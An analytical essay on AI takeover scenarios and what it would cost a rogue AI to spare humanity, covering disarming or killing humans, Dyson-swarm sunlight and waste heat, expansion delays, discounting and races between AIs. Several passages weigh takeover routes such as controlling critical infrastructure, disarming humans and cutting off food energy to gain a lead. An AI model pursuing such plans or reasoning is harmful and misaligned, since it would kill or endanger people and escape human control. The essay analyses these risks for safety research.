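An attack in this game could range from disabling an off-switch to killing everyone. Salib and Goldstein expect each side to aim for a permanent victory, because an AI that killed only one chief executive would face reprisals from a much larger group. This gives the AI a reason to ensure humans can't fight back, but it could do that by taking away their weapons and their access to its hardware.

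Some takeover strategies depend on keeping people alive. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that if robots couldn't yet do the necessary work, an AI might influence leaders and public opinion, pay people and companies, or gain control of critical infrastructure. Only a fairly small group could shut it down, mainly those who run its data centres and the governments and armed forces behind them. An AI that could control or disable that group would have no military reason to kill everyone else.

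Mass killing is more useful to an AI that can cause widespread harm but can't reliably stop the people who threaten it. This is why Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects more deaths from weaker AIs. He guesses that takeover itself would kill around a quarter of people on average if industrial expansion didn't cause extinction. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. The more rogue AIs there were, the more likely it would be that at least one stood to gain from mass death.

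A war could also become far deadlier than either side wanted. Goldstein points out that human wars often stay limited because both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as national borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side holds back partly because the other could respond in kind. An AI might have no civilians or cities, so humans would have nothing comparable to threaten. Its data centres might also be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill many people. Goldstein suggests publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster, so that the AI knows what it would lose by destroying the city.

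An AI that still needs human workers has a strong reason to limit how many people it kills. If it killed the people who run power stations and repair chip factories, it might soon shut itself down. Greenblatt adds that sparing people could help it keep human allies during a transitional period. Once robots can do all this work, humans lose that protection, though their armies may still be able to destroy the AI's data centres. An AI is therefore most likely to favour eliminating humans when it no longer needs them but can't yet disarm them. If it can disarm them before its robots are ready to replace them, it may never be in that position.

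## What it costs to leave Earth its sunlight

An AI that has disarmed humans no longer has much to fear from them, but they still need sunlight to grow food, and the AI could use that light for power. The Sun gives off 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts (NASA, 2009), almost all of which misses the planets. A Dyson swarm would capture this energy, and it would also take Earth's light unless the AI made an exception.

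According to Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020), the physicist Freeman Dyson, who brought the idea into science in 1960, meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits. Popular accounts often picture a solid shell instead. Such a shell would need a material about a billion times stiffer than any known one to avoid buckling under the Sun's gravity, and nothing would stop it drifting into the Sun. Anders Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* describes more than 100,000 separate structures orbiting in a layer about a million kilometres thick.

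### Why an AI might want all the light

Dyson (1960), in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, noted that an industry growing by 1% a year expands about a trillionfold in 3,000 years, which is very little time compared with the life of a star. Jupiter has enough material for a shell two to three metres thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, and taking the planet apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years.

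Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect that some superintelligence would want the Sun's entire output. First, a company whose AI settled for one small solar panel would call it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Second, an AI with a hundred goals would want all the energy if more energy always helped with even one of them. The first reason is about which AIs get built, so it still applies after a takeover, when the company no longer matters. The second doesn't apply to an AI whose goals can all be fully met with a limited amount of energy, and such an AI might leave most of the sunlight alone even if it didn't care about humans at all.

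Neither argument shows how difficult a swarm would be to build. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that people who expect Dyson swarms soon after AI automates its own research rarely work out this difficulty. A finished swarm's effect on Earth is easier to calculate because it depends mainly on geometry and conservation of energy.

### Earth's share

Imagine a sphere centred on the Sun that just reaches Earth. If Earth's distance from the Sun is d, the sphere has an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share of the light is therefore

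πR² / (4πd²) = R² / (4d²)

Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. That is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Yudkowsky uses the same fraction for the sunlight an AI would give up by leaving a hole for Earth in a Dyson swarm.

If an AI could never use any star but the Sun, leaving Earth its sunlight would take between a ten-billionth and a billionth of its total resources. A motive to spare the sunlight would outweigh that loss if it were worth a billionth of those resources, but not if it were worth a ten-billionth. An AI that expects to reach 4 × 10²⁰ stars would lose only about 10⁻³⁰ of its total future resources. If it gave up the whole Sun, it would lose 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of them, not counting any delay to its expansion. So the differences between the designs below matter most to an AI that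 can't or won't leave the solar system, and to any AI during the years when the Sun is its only large source of power.

### Why a real gap lets more light through

A hole in the swarm would have to stay in line with Earth, which takes a year to go around the Sun. A collector at Mercury's distance takes only 88 days, so collectors there would keep crossing the hole. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a hole that follows Earth is physically possible but not easy to set up.

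The AI could keep a band of the swarm permanently empty, all the way around the Sun in the plane of Earth's orbit. Or it could fill that band and have each collector move out of the way whenever it was about to pass between Earth and the Sun.

If the Sun were a point, neither option would lose much light. Seen from the Sun, Earth's radius spans an angle of R/d, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ radians. A band that extends this far above and below the plane of Earth's orbit takes up 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. A hole that covers only Earth's current position takes up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

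But the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and light reaches Earth from every part of its face. This light fills a tapering beam, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. A collector anywhere inside the beam casts some shadow on Earth. The figures that follow are a fresh calculation, not a published estimate. At a distance r from the Sun, the beam has a radius of

w = S(1 − r/d) + R(r/d)

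where S is the Sun's radius, which NASA gives as 695,500 km. At Mercury's average distance of 57.9 million km, w is about 429,000 km, which is more than the distance from Earth to the Moon.

- The empty band now takes up w/r of the sphere, or 0.74%. That is about 170 times the figure for a point-like Sun.
- The moving hole takes up w²/(4r²), or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. That is about 30,000 times the figure for a point-like Sun, because only one part in 30,000 of the light that comes through the hole hits Earth. The rest goes past it.

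Freely orbiting collectors also can't cover the rest of the sphere and leave the band empty. The plane of every orbit passes through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit must cross the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each trip around. The collectors would have to hover instead, held up against the Sun's gravity by the pressure of sunlight. Wright calculates that a sheet can do this if it weighs about 0.8 grams per square metre, roughly as much as the thinnest gold leaf. An AI might manage to build power-generating equipment that light, but orbiting collectors wouldn't have this weight limit.

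A hole that moves with Earth looks much more practical. A flat collector could let the sunlight through without leaving its orbit by turning edge-on to the Sun, like a slat in a blind. At Mercury's distance, a collector on a randomly tilted orbit would have to do this for around four hours about once every 30 years.

With the right timing, some collectors would never have to turn. A collector slightly farther out than Mercury, at 0.40 astronomical units (AU, Earth's average distance from the Sun), completes an orbit in exactly a quarter of a year, so it repeats the same path relative to Earth every year. If it misses the beam in the first year, it will keep missing it, though the AI would have to correct for small disturbances. For orbits at right angles to Earth's, only about 2% of the possible timings would take a collector through the beam.

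Either way, the AI would have to maintain the swarm for as long as it wanted Earth to have light. Broken collectors that stayed facing the Sun would drift across the hole and block some of the light. Maintenance would take very little energy, but someone or something would have to keep managing it, which adds to a, the effort of organising human survival.

### Recovering or replacing the light

The AI could build a ring of collectors outside Earth's orbit to catch the light that goes past the planet. The ring would never shade Earth, and it could cut the loss back to nearly 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. But sunlight spreads out as it travels, so a ring at 1.5 AU would need about a quarter as much collecting area as the whole inner swarm to catch everything that came through the empty band. It would add only 0.74% to the light collected.

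Making the inner swarm a little denser would be cheaper. Collectors on random orbits shade one another, so a swarm never catches quite everything. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, gives the share caught as

1 − e^(−τ)

where τ is the total area of the collectors divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. With τ at 3, the swarm catches 95% of the light. Adding about 5% more collectors would then make up for the loss through an empty band. The same formula implies that a swarm built with no thought for Earth might still let some sunlight reach it. At τ = 3, Earth would get 5% of its normal light, roughly the brightness of an overcast day. Most crops would fail, but the planet wouldn't be completely dark.

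The AI could also light Earth without leaving a gap in the swarm. The forum question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* includes the suggestion that an AI nice enough to leave Earth alone could probably redirect sunlight to it using few of its resources. It could, for example, use orbiting lamps powered by the swarm. Even if only an eighth of the energy collected for the lamps came out as light, full daylight would take about 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. That is eight times Yudkowsky's figure, but nearly 4,000 times less than a moving hole would let through.

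Yudkowsky and Soares mention proposals to lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants, which would capture its energy more completely. If the AI dismantled the Sun this way, lamps could still light Earth, but a gap in the swarm would not help once the Sun had dimmed.

### The heat from the collectors

Even if a swarm let sunlight through to Earth, the enormous amount of heat it gave off would also be a problem. Wright explains that a swarm that uses its energy on the spot must eventually radiate all of it away. It can't store the energy for long, since the Sun's output would soon heat it until it fell apart. More efficient machines wouldn't reduce this heat. At Earth's distance from the Sun, the laws of thermodynamics would allow a swarm to use about 95% of the sunlight, but a computer turns the electricity it uses into heat. Dyson noted that such an object would radiate as much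 as the star hidden inside it, but in the infrared.

By Wright's formula, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would have a temperature of about 630 K, or 360°C. Most of its radiation would have wavelengths around 5 micrometres, about ten times those of visible light. The effect on Earth would depend on whether the swarm had a gap and where its energy went.

If the swarm had no gap and used all its energy on the spot, Earth would still receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared. The planet might stay warm, but plants can't photosynthesise with infrared, so the food chain would collapse. This is why Yudkowsky specifies that the light coming through the gap must not have been turned into infrared. The exact temperature is hard to predict, because Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight and would absorb more of the infrared, but the atmosphere would absorb much of it before it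 reached the ground.

A gap in the panels would let sunlight through but wouldn't remove the infrared they emit, so Earth would receive about twice as much power as it does now. The temperature at which a planet gives off as much heat as it absorbs rises with the fourth root of the power it receives. Doubling the power would raise that temperature for Earth from 255 K to about 303 K, an increase of nearly 50 K before any change in clouds, ice or water vapour. With only a gap, plants would have sunlight but would die from the heat. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn that infrared from the panels would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully.

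Directing the swarm's infrared away from Earth need not waste much energy, since only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of it would otherwise hit Earth and the AI has no use for it anyway. But radiators normally emit in many directions, so keeping them all turned away from Earth would restrict the whole swarm's design. A screen that let visible light through and reflected infrared might be simpler. Seen from Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would span about 46 degrees of the sky. To cover it, a screen 1.5 million km from Earth would have to be about 1.3 million km across, which is 0.003% of the swarm's area. This is also a new estimate, and it ignores the difficulty of holding such a large screen in place.

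Earth could instead become too cold if the AI sent energy out of the swarm, for example by beaming it to spacecraft or turning it into antimatter fuel. If a third of the energy left this way and the swarm had no gap, Earth would receive a third less heat and cool by about 25 K. By Wright's formula, an ideal swarm at Mercury's distance could send out about 95% of the energy, which would cool Earth to around 120 K, or −150°C. An AI that alternated between computing at home and launching probes could swing Earth between overheating and freezing, unless it controlled the planet's heat separately.

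### Building beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm outside Earth's orbit never blocks Earth's sunlight, so it needs no gap to let sunlight through. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated how such a swarm of silicon solar panels would affect Earth. He told pv magazine that a project on this scale is, at least today, "absurd and comical", but his calculation uses ordinary physics. It balances the energy that the panels and Earth absorb against the energy they emit.

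Peters found that complete spheres inside Earth's orbit were impractical because they either got too hot for their own panels to work well or took too much of Earth's sunlight. A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit could stay cool enough to generate power efficiently, but it would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Earth would still receive full sunlight and would also absorb infrared from panels in every direction, so it could no longer cool itself by radiating into cold space.

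His compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 AU that covers 22% of the sphere. The panels would have a black outer coating to help them radiate heat away from the Sun. They would generate 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, or 4% of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3 K. Building them would require 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Because the swarm would let 78% of the sunlight escape, sparing Earth this way would forgo far more of the Sun's output than leaving a moving hole would.

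That limit depends partly on how efficiently silicon panels convert light into electricity, so it may not fully apply to a superintelligence that uses other technology. pv magazine reports that the best panels in the study could convert at most 25% of the light at Earth's distance from the Sun. In *Solar Thermoradiative-Photovoltaic Energy Conversion*, Tervo, Callahan and colleagues propose a device that combines two kinds of cell. A simple version could convert at most 45% of ordinary sunlight, and the design's ultimate limit is 85%. A swarm with 22% coverage would generate about 10% of the Sun's output at 45% efficiency and 19% at 85% efficiency, instead of 4%.

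Better conversion wouldn't let the AI cover more of the sky, however. If it used the extra electricity inside the swarm, the electricity would turn into heat there, and Earth would warm just as much. The heat limit depends on how much of the sky the collectors cover, how far away they are and which way they radiate, not on which semiconductor they use.

Distance can. A simple energy balance shows how, ignoring the atmosphere and treating the shell as perfectly black. If Earth's temperature seen from space is 255 K and the shell's is T, then Earth inside the shell settles at

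(255⁴ + T⁴)^(1/4)

A complete shell at Earth's distance from the Sun has a temperature of about 394 K, and this temperature falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the shell's distance from the Sun. At 1.1 AU the shell would warm Earth by about 140 K, close to the figure from Peters's study. The warming would be about 58 K with the shell at 2.13 AU, and 3 K at 11 AU, a little beyond Saturn. If the AI built the shell far enough out, it could therefore capture almost all of the Sun's light and change Earth's climate only about as much as Peters's partial swarm would.

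The obstacle is the amount of material. A shell at 11 AU has about 120 times the area of Peters's partial swarm, so with panels as heavy as his, it would need two to three times the mass of the Earth. His panels work out at about 460 grams per square metre. If the AI could make collectors that weighed one gram per square metre, the shell would need only about a quarter of the silicon in his design. The 4% limit therefore reflects the choice of heavy panels at 2.13 AU more than it reflects physical limits.

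Wright finds that small, hot swarms do the most work for a given amount of material. Light is stronger near the Sun, and a sphere at Mercury's distance has only a thirtieth of the area of one at 2.13 AU. An AI that was short of material or in a hurry would therefore start inside Earth's orbit, where its collectors could block sunlight from reaching Earth.

An AI that had plenty of material but wanted as much computation as possible might later move its swarm outward, because a colder computer can perform more operations with the same energy. At the theoretical limit, a swarm at 2.13 AU could do about two and a half times as much computing as one at Mercury's distance. Such an AI would have its own reason to clear the space between Earth and the Sun. But its warm machinery would then surround Earth, so it would have to build much farther out or find some way to keep the heat off the planet.

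The table counts only the sunlight each design gives up, not the extra material or any time lost in building. The figures for Peters's swarm and for the complete shell just outside Earth's orbit are based on his study, and the others come from the calculations above.

| Design | Sunlight given up, as a share of the Sun's output | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Dense swarm at Mercury's distance, no gap, energy used on the spot | None | Earth may stay warm, but plants die; people need shelters with artificial light |
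| Dense swarm at Mercury's distance, no gap, most energy beamed away | None | Earth freezes; people need heated shelters |
| Hole for Earth, with outer collectors catching all the light that misses it | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Life outdoors, if the AI keeps the infrared off Earth |
| No gap, but lamps in orbit around Earth | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | Life outdoors, if the AI keeps the infrared off Earth |
| Collectors at Mercury's distance that turn edge-on in front of Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Life outdoors, if the AI keeps the infrared off Earth |
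| Hovering collectors at Mercury's distance, with a permanently empty band | 0.74% | Life outdoors, if the AI keeps the infrared off Earth |
| Peters's partial swarm at 2.13 AU | 78% | Life outdoors, with less than 3 K of warming |
| Complete shell just outside Earth's orbit | At most 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Nothing outdoors, after about 140 K of warming |
| Complete shell of very light collectors at 11 AU | At most 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Life outdoors, with about 3 K of warming |

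## What sparing Earth costs in the first years of expansion

Sparing humans takes the largest share of the AI's resources in the first few months after it takes control. At that point it has only the power stations, mines and factories that humans built, and billions of people still depend on them. A finished Dyson swarm would later supply so much power that Earth's sunlight would hardly matter to the AI.

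### What eight billion people use

A human body runs on about 100 watts. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, multiply this by eight billion people to get 0.8 trillion watts. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, put world energy use at 16.8 trillion watts in 2013, and it has since grown to nearly 20 trillion. Human bodies alone therefore use the equivalent of about 4% of the energy supply that the AI would take over.

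Growing food takes much more than that. Schramski and colleagues report that 15–30% of the world's energy goes into supplying food, mostly as fossil fuels for irrigation, fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, not counting the sunlight on the fields. Earth's plants store about 63 trillion watts as new growth, and humans take about 30% of it, according to *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?*. That comes to 19 trillion watts, more than twenty times what human bodies use, because much of it goes to livestock, firewood and waste. The share is hard to measure, and *How does the Earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* gives a range of 10–55% for plant growth on land, with 40% as the best guess.

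The AI could free the farmland by growing crops under lamps. Assuming 1% of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding everyone would take 80 trillion watts. That is four times the power the world uses today, so at first the AI would have to leave the farms alone or let people starve.

| | Power, in trillions of watts | Share of present world energy use | Share of sunlight reaching Earth | Share of the Sun's output |
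|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | 0.8 | 4% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Fuel and electricity for today's food supply | 3–6 | 15–30% | 2–3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All food grown under lamps | 80 | 400% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

A large share at the start needn't mean a large loss in the end. Suppose the AI puts all its spare energy into growth, so that its industry doubles every T days, and it sets aside a constant power s for people. If the industry starts with power E, it will reach every later size behind schedule by about

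delay = −(T / ln 2) × ln(1 − s/E)

A further assumption is that the AI's industry doubles every 30 days. This is extreme, since the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. At that rate, setting aside 4% of the energy from the first day would delay the AI by 1.8 days, and keeping today's food supply running would delay it by one to two weeks. If the AI waited until its industry used as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth, growing everyone's food under lamps would delay it by only half an hour.

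### How soon the heat becomes dangerous

The AI's growth threatens people more than competition for energy does. Almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) explains that energy from fossil fuels or fusion adds to the heat Earth already gets from the Sun, so the planet must get hotter to radiate it all into space.

Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Temperature rises with the fourth root of heat, so 1% more heat raises the average surface temperature of 288 K by about 0.25%, or 0.7 K.

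That 1% is 1,200 trillion watts, about sixty times present energy use. Six doublings would reach it.

| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Eventual warming | Doublings from present energy use | Time at one doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 K | 6 | 6 months |
| 10% | 7 K | 9 | 9 months |
| 180% | 85 K, enough to boil water | 13 | 13 months |

These figures leave out changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, so the real warming would probably be greater. It would also come later, because the oceans take time to heat up. But when energy use doubles every month, the upper ocean delays the worst warming by only a few months.

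Human industry could reach the same limits without AI, though far more slowly. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by roughly 1% a year. This is consistent with the table, since thirteen doublings at that rate take a little over 900 years.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the land would have absorbed most of that light anyway. But panels that convert 20% of the light would have to cover about a fifth of all land to supply 1,200 trillion watts. With either source of power, an AI that wants to keep Earth livable has about six doublings to move its further growth into space. It would also have to control carbon dioxide, dust and toxic waste, which could become dangerous sooner.

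### Moving into space

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how long it would take to turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power launches material into space, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost. Half of the planet becomes thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto generators, and a third of the energy they catch reaches Mercury as useful power. Each batch of material takes five years to go from the mine to its final orbit, where it starts to power more mining.

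Under these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years. The collecting area has to double about 55 times, or once every seven months. Armstrong and Sandberg note that the details matter little as long as each generation of collectors can build a larger one. By the same arithmetic, shortening the cycle from five years to six months would cut the total time to around five years.

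Most of the mirrors go up at the end, so Earth would keep nearly all its sunlight for about the first 27 years of the original timetable. The AI wouldn't have to make a decision about Earth's sunlight until near the end, but it would have to make one about heat from industry on Earth much earlier, when it was using about one part in 300 billion of the Sun's output.

Obeying the heat limit wouldn't stop the AI from sending equipment to Mercury. At the density of Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors, a square kilometre of collectors weighs about 4,000 tonnes. An industry running on 1,200 trillion watts uses enough energy in a fifth of a second to lift that much out of Earth's gravity. Even if the launchers wasted 99% of their energy, they would need only as much as the industry uses in 20 seconds.

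By sparing Earth, the AI gives up the further growth it could have had there. Suppose that when it reaches the heat limit, its industry in space is half as large as its industry on Earth. If the factories on Earth then did nothing more to help, the industry in space would need one doubling to catch up, which takes 30 days at the assumed rate. If it were only a thousandth as large, it would need ten doublings, or 300 days. These delays cover about the same range as Christiano's and Greenblatt's guesses, which run from a month to a year. The second example is pessimistic, because the factories on Earth could keep running at a constant level and ship their products into space. An AI that started moving early might lose only a few days. Nobody has built self-reproducing machines of this kind for Earth or space, and the delay would be longer if those in space reproduced more slowly.

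### What else the AI could take from Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares estimated from memory that the fuel in living things equals about ten days' worth of sunlight per square metre. Published figures give a lower number. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, though the true figure could be up to 1.7 times higher or lower. Schramski and colleagues convert the same total to 19.2 × 10²¹ joules. The sunlight that reaches Earth in one day carries 15 × 10²¹ joules, so burning every living thing would release as much energy as about 1.3 days of sunlight, or 1.8 days counting only the sunlight that Earth absorbs.

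Soares's figure is therefore several times too high for the whole planet, but it is much closer for land, where nearly all the biomass is. The 470 billion tonnes of carbon there hold about as much energy as land receives from sunlight in a week. The AI couldn't easily collect all the world's biomass, because about 15% of it, mainly microbes, lies deep underground or beneath the seafloor, and digging that up might take more energy than it contains. The 320 billion tonnes of carbon above ground would yield less energy than the planet receives from sunlight in a day.

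Burning all living things would release enough energy to meet the world's present energy use for about 30 years, which would still be a lot in the first weeks of expansion. At the 1% heat limit, the same fuel would last six months. A complete Dyson swarm would collect that much energy in 50 microseconds.

But an AI in its first weeks would have plenty of fuel. Schramski and colleagues put recoverable fossil fuels at up to 40 × 10²¹ joules, about twice the energy in all living things, and coal is easier to collect and burn than wet plants. The AI's growth would depend more on how fast it could build power stations and factories. Burning forests might save it a few days if there were local fuel shortages, which supports Christiano's view of the biosphere's energy as a rounding error.

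Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI might also want water from Earth to cool its computers and matter to build probes. Heating the oceans to boiling point and turning them into steam would absorb roughly 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. In principle, an industry that doubled every 30 days could dump its heat into them for about 20 months after passing the 1% limit. This is the best reason for an AI in a hurry to stay on Earth and ruin it. Even then, its power use would reach only about one part in 400,000 of the Sun's output before the water ran out, and it would have to move into space to grow further.

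Earth's matter is much less useful. In *Eternity in six hours*, the fastest design that can slow down at its destination is a five-kilogram probe with an antimatter engine and a 30-gram machine that can copy itself. Sending 40 of them to each of about 4 billion galaxies would take 165 billion probes, weighing 0.8 billion tonnes in total. The world makes that much steel in less than six months. The AI could take that much matter from Mercury, the Moon or an asteroid, or from Earth without leaving anyone much worse off.

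Launching these probes would take all the useful power of a complete swarm for about 2.3 hours. (The six hours of the title are for heavier, fusion-powered probes.) A swarm that covered only 1% of the sky could launch them in ten days. An AI that mainly wanted distant galaxies could therefore send its probes before noticeably dimming the sunlight on Earth. This depends on the self-copying machine being very small. With a 500-tonne one, the launches would take a complete swarm more than 4,000 years.

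### What a delay loses

The universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach anything within 16.5 billion light years, measured by present distances. Each year of waiting shortens this radius by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

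3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. It amounts to about three of the 20 billion galaxies that light could still reach. Probes slower than light can reach fewer galaxies, but he finds the share lost to delay is almost the same at any speed above 2% of light speed.

A one-year delay therefore loses the AI 200 parts per trillion of its total future resources, and a 30-day delay loses it 16. Sixteen parts per trillion of 4 × 10²⁰ stars is between six and seven billion stars, a little less than one for every person alive. Christiano's range for what an AI would gain by killing humans, one part in a trillion to one part in a billion, corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

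At the same rate, an AI that valued sparing humans at a billionth of its total future resources would accept a delay of up to five years to do so, and one that valued it at a trillionth would accept less than two days. The AI described in the comments on Greenblatt's notes, which counts each death as a loss of 1 and each star as a gain of 1,000, would wait about 50 minutes to save everyone.

Ord's rate doesn't include the starlight wasted while the AI waits. The Sun has about 5 billion years of fuel left, so a year's delay also wastes about one part in 5 billion of its remaining output. If every star were like the Sun, including this waste would roughly double the loss. But many stars will last far longer, and the smallest should burn for trillions of years, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

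The rate could also be wrong if cosmologists have misunderstood dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. Ord warns that his limits might not apply if the acceleration doesn't continue. In that case fewer galaxies would become unreachable, and the AI would probably lose even less by waiting.

Ord says there is "not really" any cause to rush. A year's delay, he argues, is worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion, or raises the chance of a successful launch by as much. A patient AI would probably find many improvements that large, and would spend years testing its probes before sending them. If it used the same years to move its industry off Earth, keeping people alive might not delay the launch at all.

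### Impatient AIs

The losses are this small only for an AI that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists impatience as one of three things that could defeat a very small motive to spare people. The others are a race between AIs that can't coordinate and a failure to act on the motive. He guesses there is about a 20% chance that reasons like these would make such a motive insufficient.

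Suppose an AI values everything it gets 1% less for each year it has to wait. It would then lose about 0.08% of the value of its future from a 30-day delay, fifty million times what a fully patient AI would lose. A motive for sparing Earth that was worth only a billionth of that future would be too weak to justify the delay.

The AI wouldn't have to be nearly that impatient. Greenblatt suggests that extremely small motives would fail if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one part in a million. At a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, a month's delay loses one part in a million. An AI with that rate would seem extraordinarily patient to us, since it would value something 1,000 years away at almost 99% of its present worth. But it would value anything it received from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, at about a ten-trillionth of its present worth.

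An AI that discounts the future at a steady rate can't be both in a hurry and strongly motivated by distant galaxies, so the arguments from impatience and from lost galaxies apply to different AIs. To value resources it would get in 10 billion years at more than a third of their present worth, an AI would have to discount by no more than about one part in 10 billion a year. At that rate, impatience would add at most 8 parts per trillion to the loss from a month's delay.

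Impatience can also work in people's favour, because the deaths would come now, while the AI would get to most of the stars it could reach much later. Suppose the AI that counts each death as 1 and each star as 1,000 has a discount rate of 1% a year. Even if it travelled at almost the speed of light, all the stars it could ever reach would be worth only about as much to it as 100,000 stars today, or 100 million on its scale. Eight billion deaths would count eighty times as much. This AI would therefore accept any delay to save everyone, whereas a patient version would let everyone die to avoid an hour's delay.

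This reversal requires the AI to care about living people for their own sake. If it would keep them alive only for something it expects later, such as compensation from aliens, impatience makes that reward less attractive and the delay worse. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because a takeover takes time and much of the value may be gone by the end. They would also be more willing to accept a deal with humans that rewards them sooner.

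Even a patient AI would have reason to hurry if waiting were dangerous. Suppose that until its first probes leave, the AI has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of losing everything to an accident or an attack. Waiting an extra 30 days would then lose it 0.8 parts per million on average, about 50,000 times as much as it would lose to the expansion of the universe. Christiano's and Greenblatt's low figures therefore depend on the AI being very safe while it waits. It could shorten the dangerous period by sending a few probes well before it had filled Earth with factories, and then take its time over the rest.

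### Races between AIs

A takeover might leave several AIs in control, with different goals and no ruler above them. Christiano thought conflict between them was the most likely reason for humanity to die, since an AI that delayed even a few days could then lose much of its share.

Imagine two AIs with equally large industries that double every T days. One pauses for D days to protect people, and the other doesn't. Both then grow until they have claimed everything within reach, and each keeps a share in proportion to its size. The AI that paused ends up with

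1 / (1 + 2^(D/T))

of the total. If both the pause and the doubling time are 30 days, its share falls from a half to a third. It has lost a sixth of all resources, ten billion times what the same delay would lose an AI with no rival.

| Delay | Lost by a patient AI with no rival | Lost by an AI with no rival that discounts at 1% a year | Lost by one of two equal rivals, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
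| 1 hour | 0.02 parts per trillion | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 0.5 parts per trillion | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 16 parts per trillion | 0.08% | 17% |
| 1 year | 200 parts per trillion | 1% | almost 50%, its entire share |

In such a race, an AI willing to give up a billionth of the total to spare humans would accept a pause of about 15 milliseconds. Slower growth would reduce the loss from a pause, but not by enough to save people. If the industries took a year to double, a 30-day pause would still lose the AI 1.4% of the total.

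The formula could understate how much the AI that pauses loses. If both AIs send probes at the same speed, the probes that leave a month later arrive everywhere a month later, and every galaxy may already be taken. The formula could also overstate the loss. A small lead would make little difference if the AIs divided the sky before launching, or if a defender could hold its territory against a much larger attacker.

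The first weeks would be especially dangerous for people, because feeding them then takes the largest share of the AIs' energy. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's power stations and each provides the energy to feed half of the world's people. If one stops providing it, that AI gains a lead of one to two weeks and ends up with between 54% and 59% of everything. Once both AIs' industries have grown a thousandfold, doing this gains almost nothing. An AI that wanted people to survive would find it hardest to support them in the first weeks, when they needed it most, and later generosity couldn't help those who had already died.

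A tiny, steady loss of growth hardly matters in a race. An AI that gave up a billionth of its growth to spare humans would fall behind by only a few millionths of 1% over 55 doublings. It could fall much further behind if sparing them forced it to stop or to give up its best sites, for example by closing factories on Earth before it had replacements in space.

Soares, replying to Christiano, said he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the race might end within a few doublings, before waste heat had warmed Earth much. The winner would then be free to spare whoever was left. A short race could still kill billions, though, if the AIs seized farms and power stations or used weapons that made the planet uninhabitable.

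The main reply to the argument from races is that the AIs could agree to share the loss. If both of the equal rivals pause for 30 days, neither gains on the other, and each loses only 16 trillionths of its half. This could work even if only one of them cares about people. The other would lose 8 trillionths of the total by waiting, and the first could offer it 10 trillionths in return. Counting its own delay, the AI that cares would give up 18 trillionths, which a motive worth a billionth easily outweighs.

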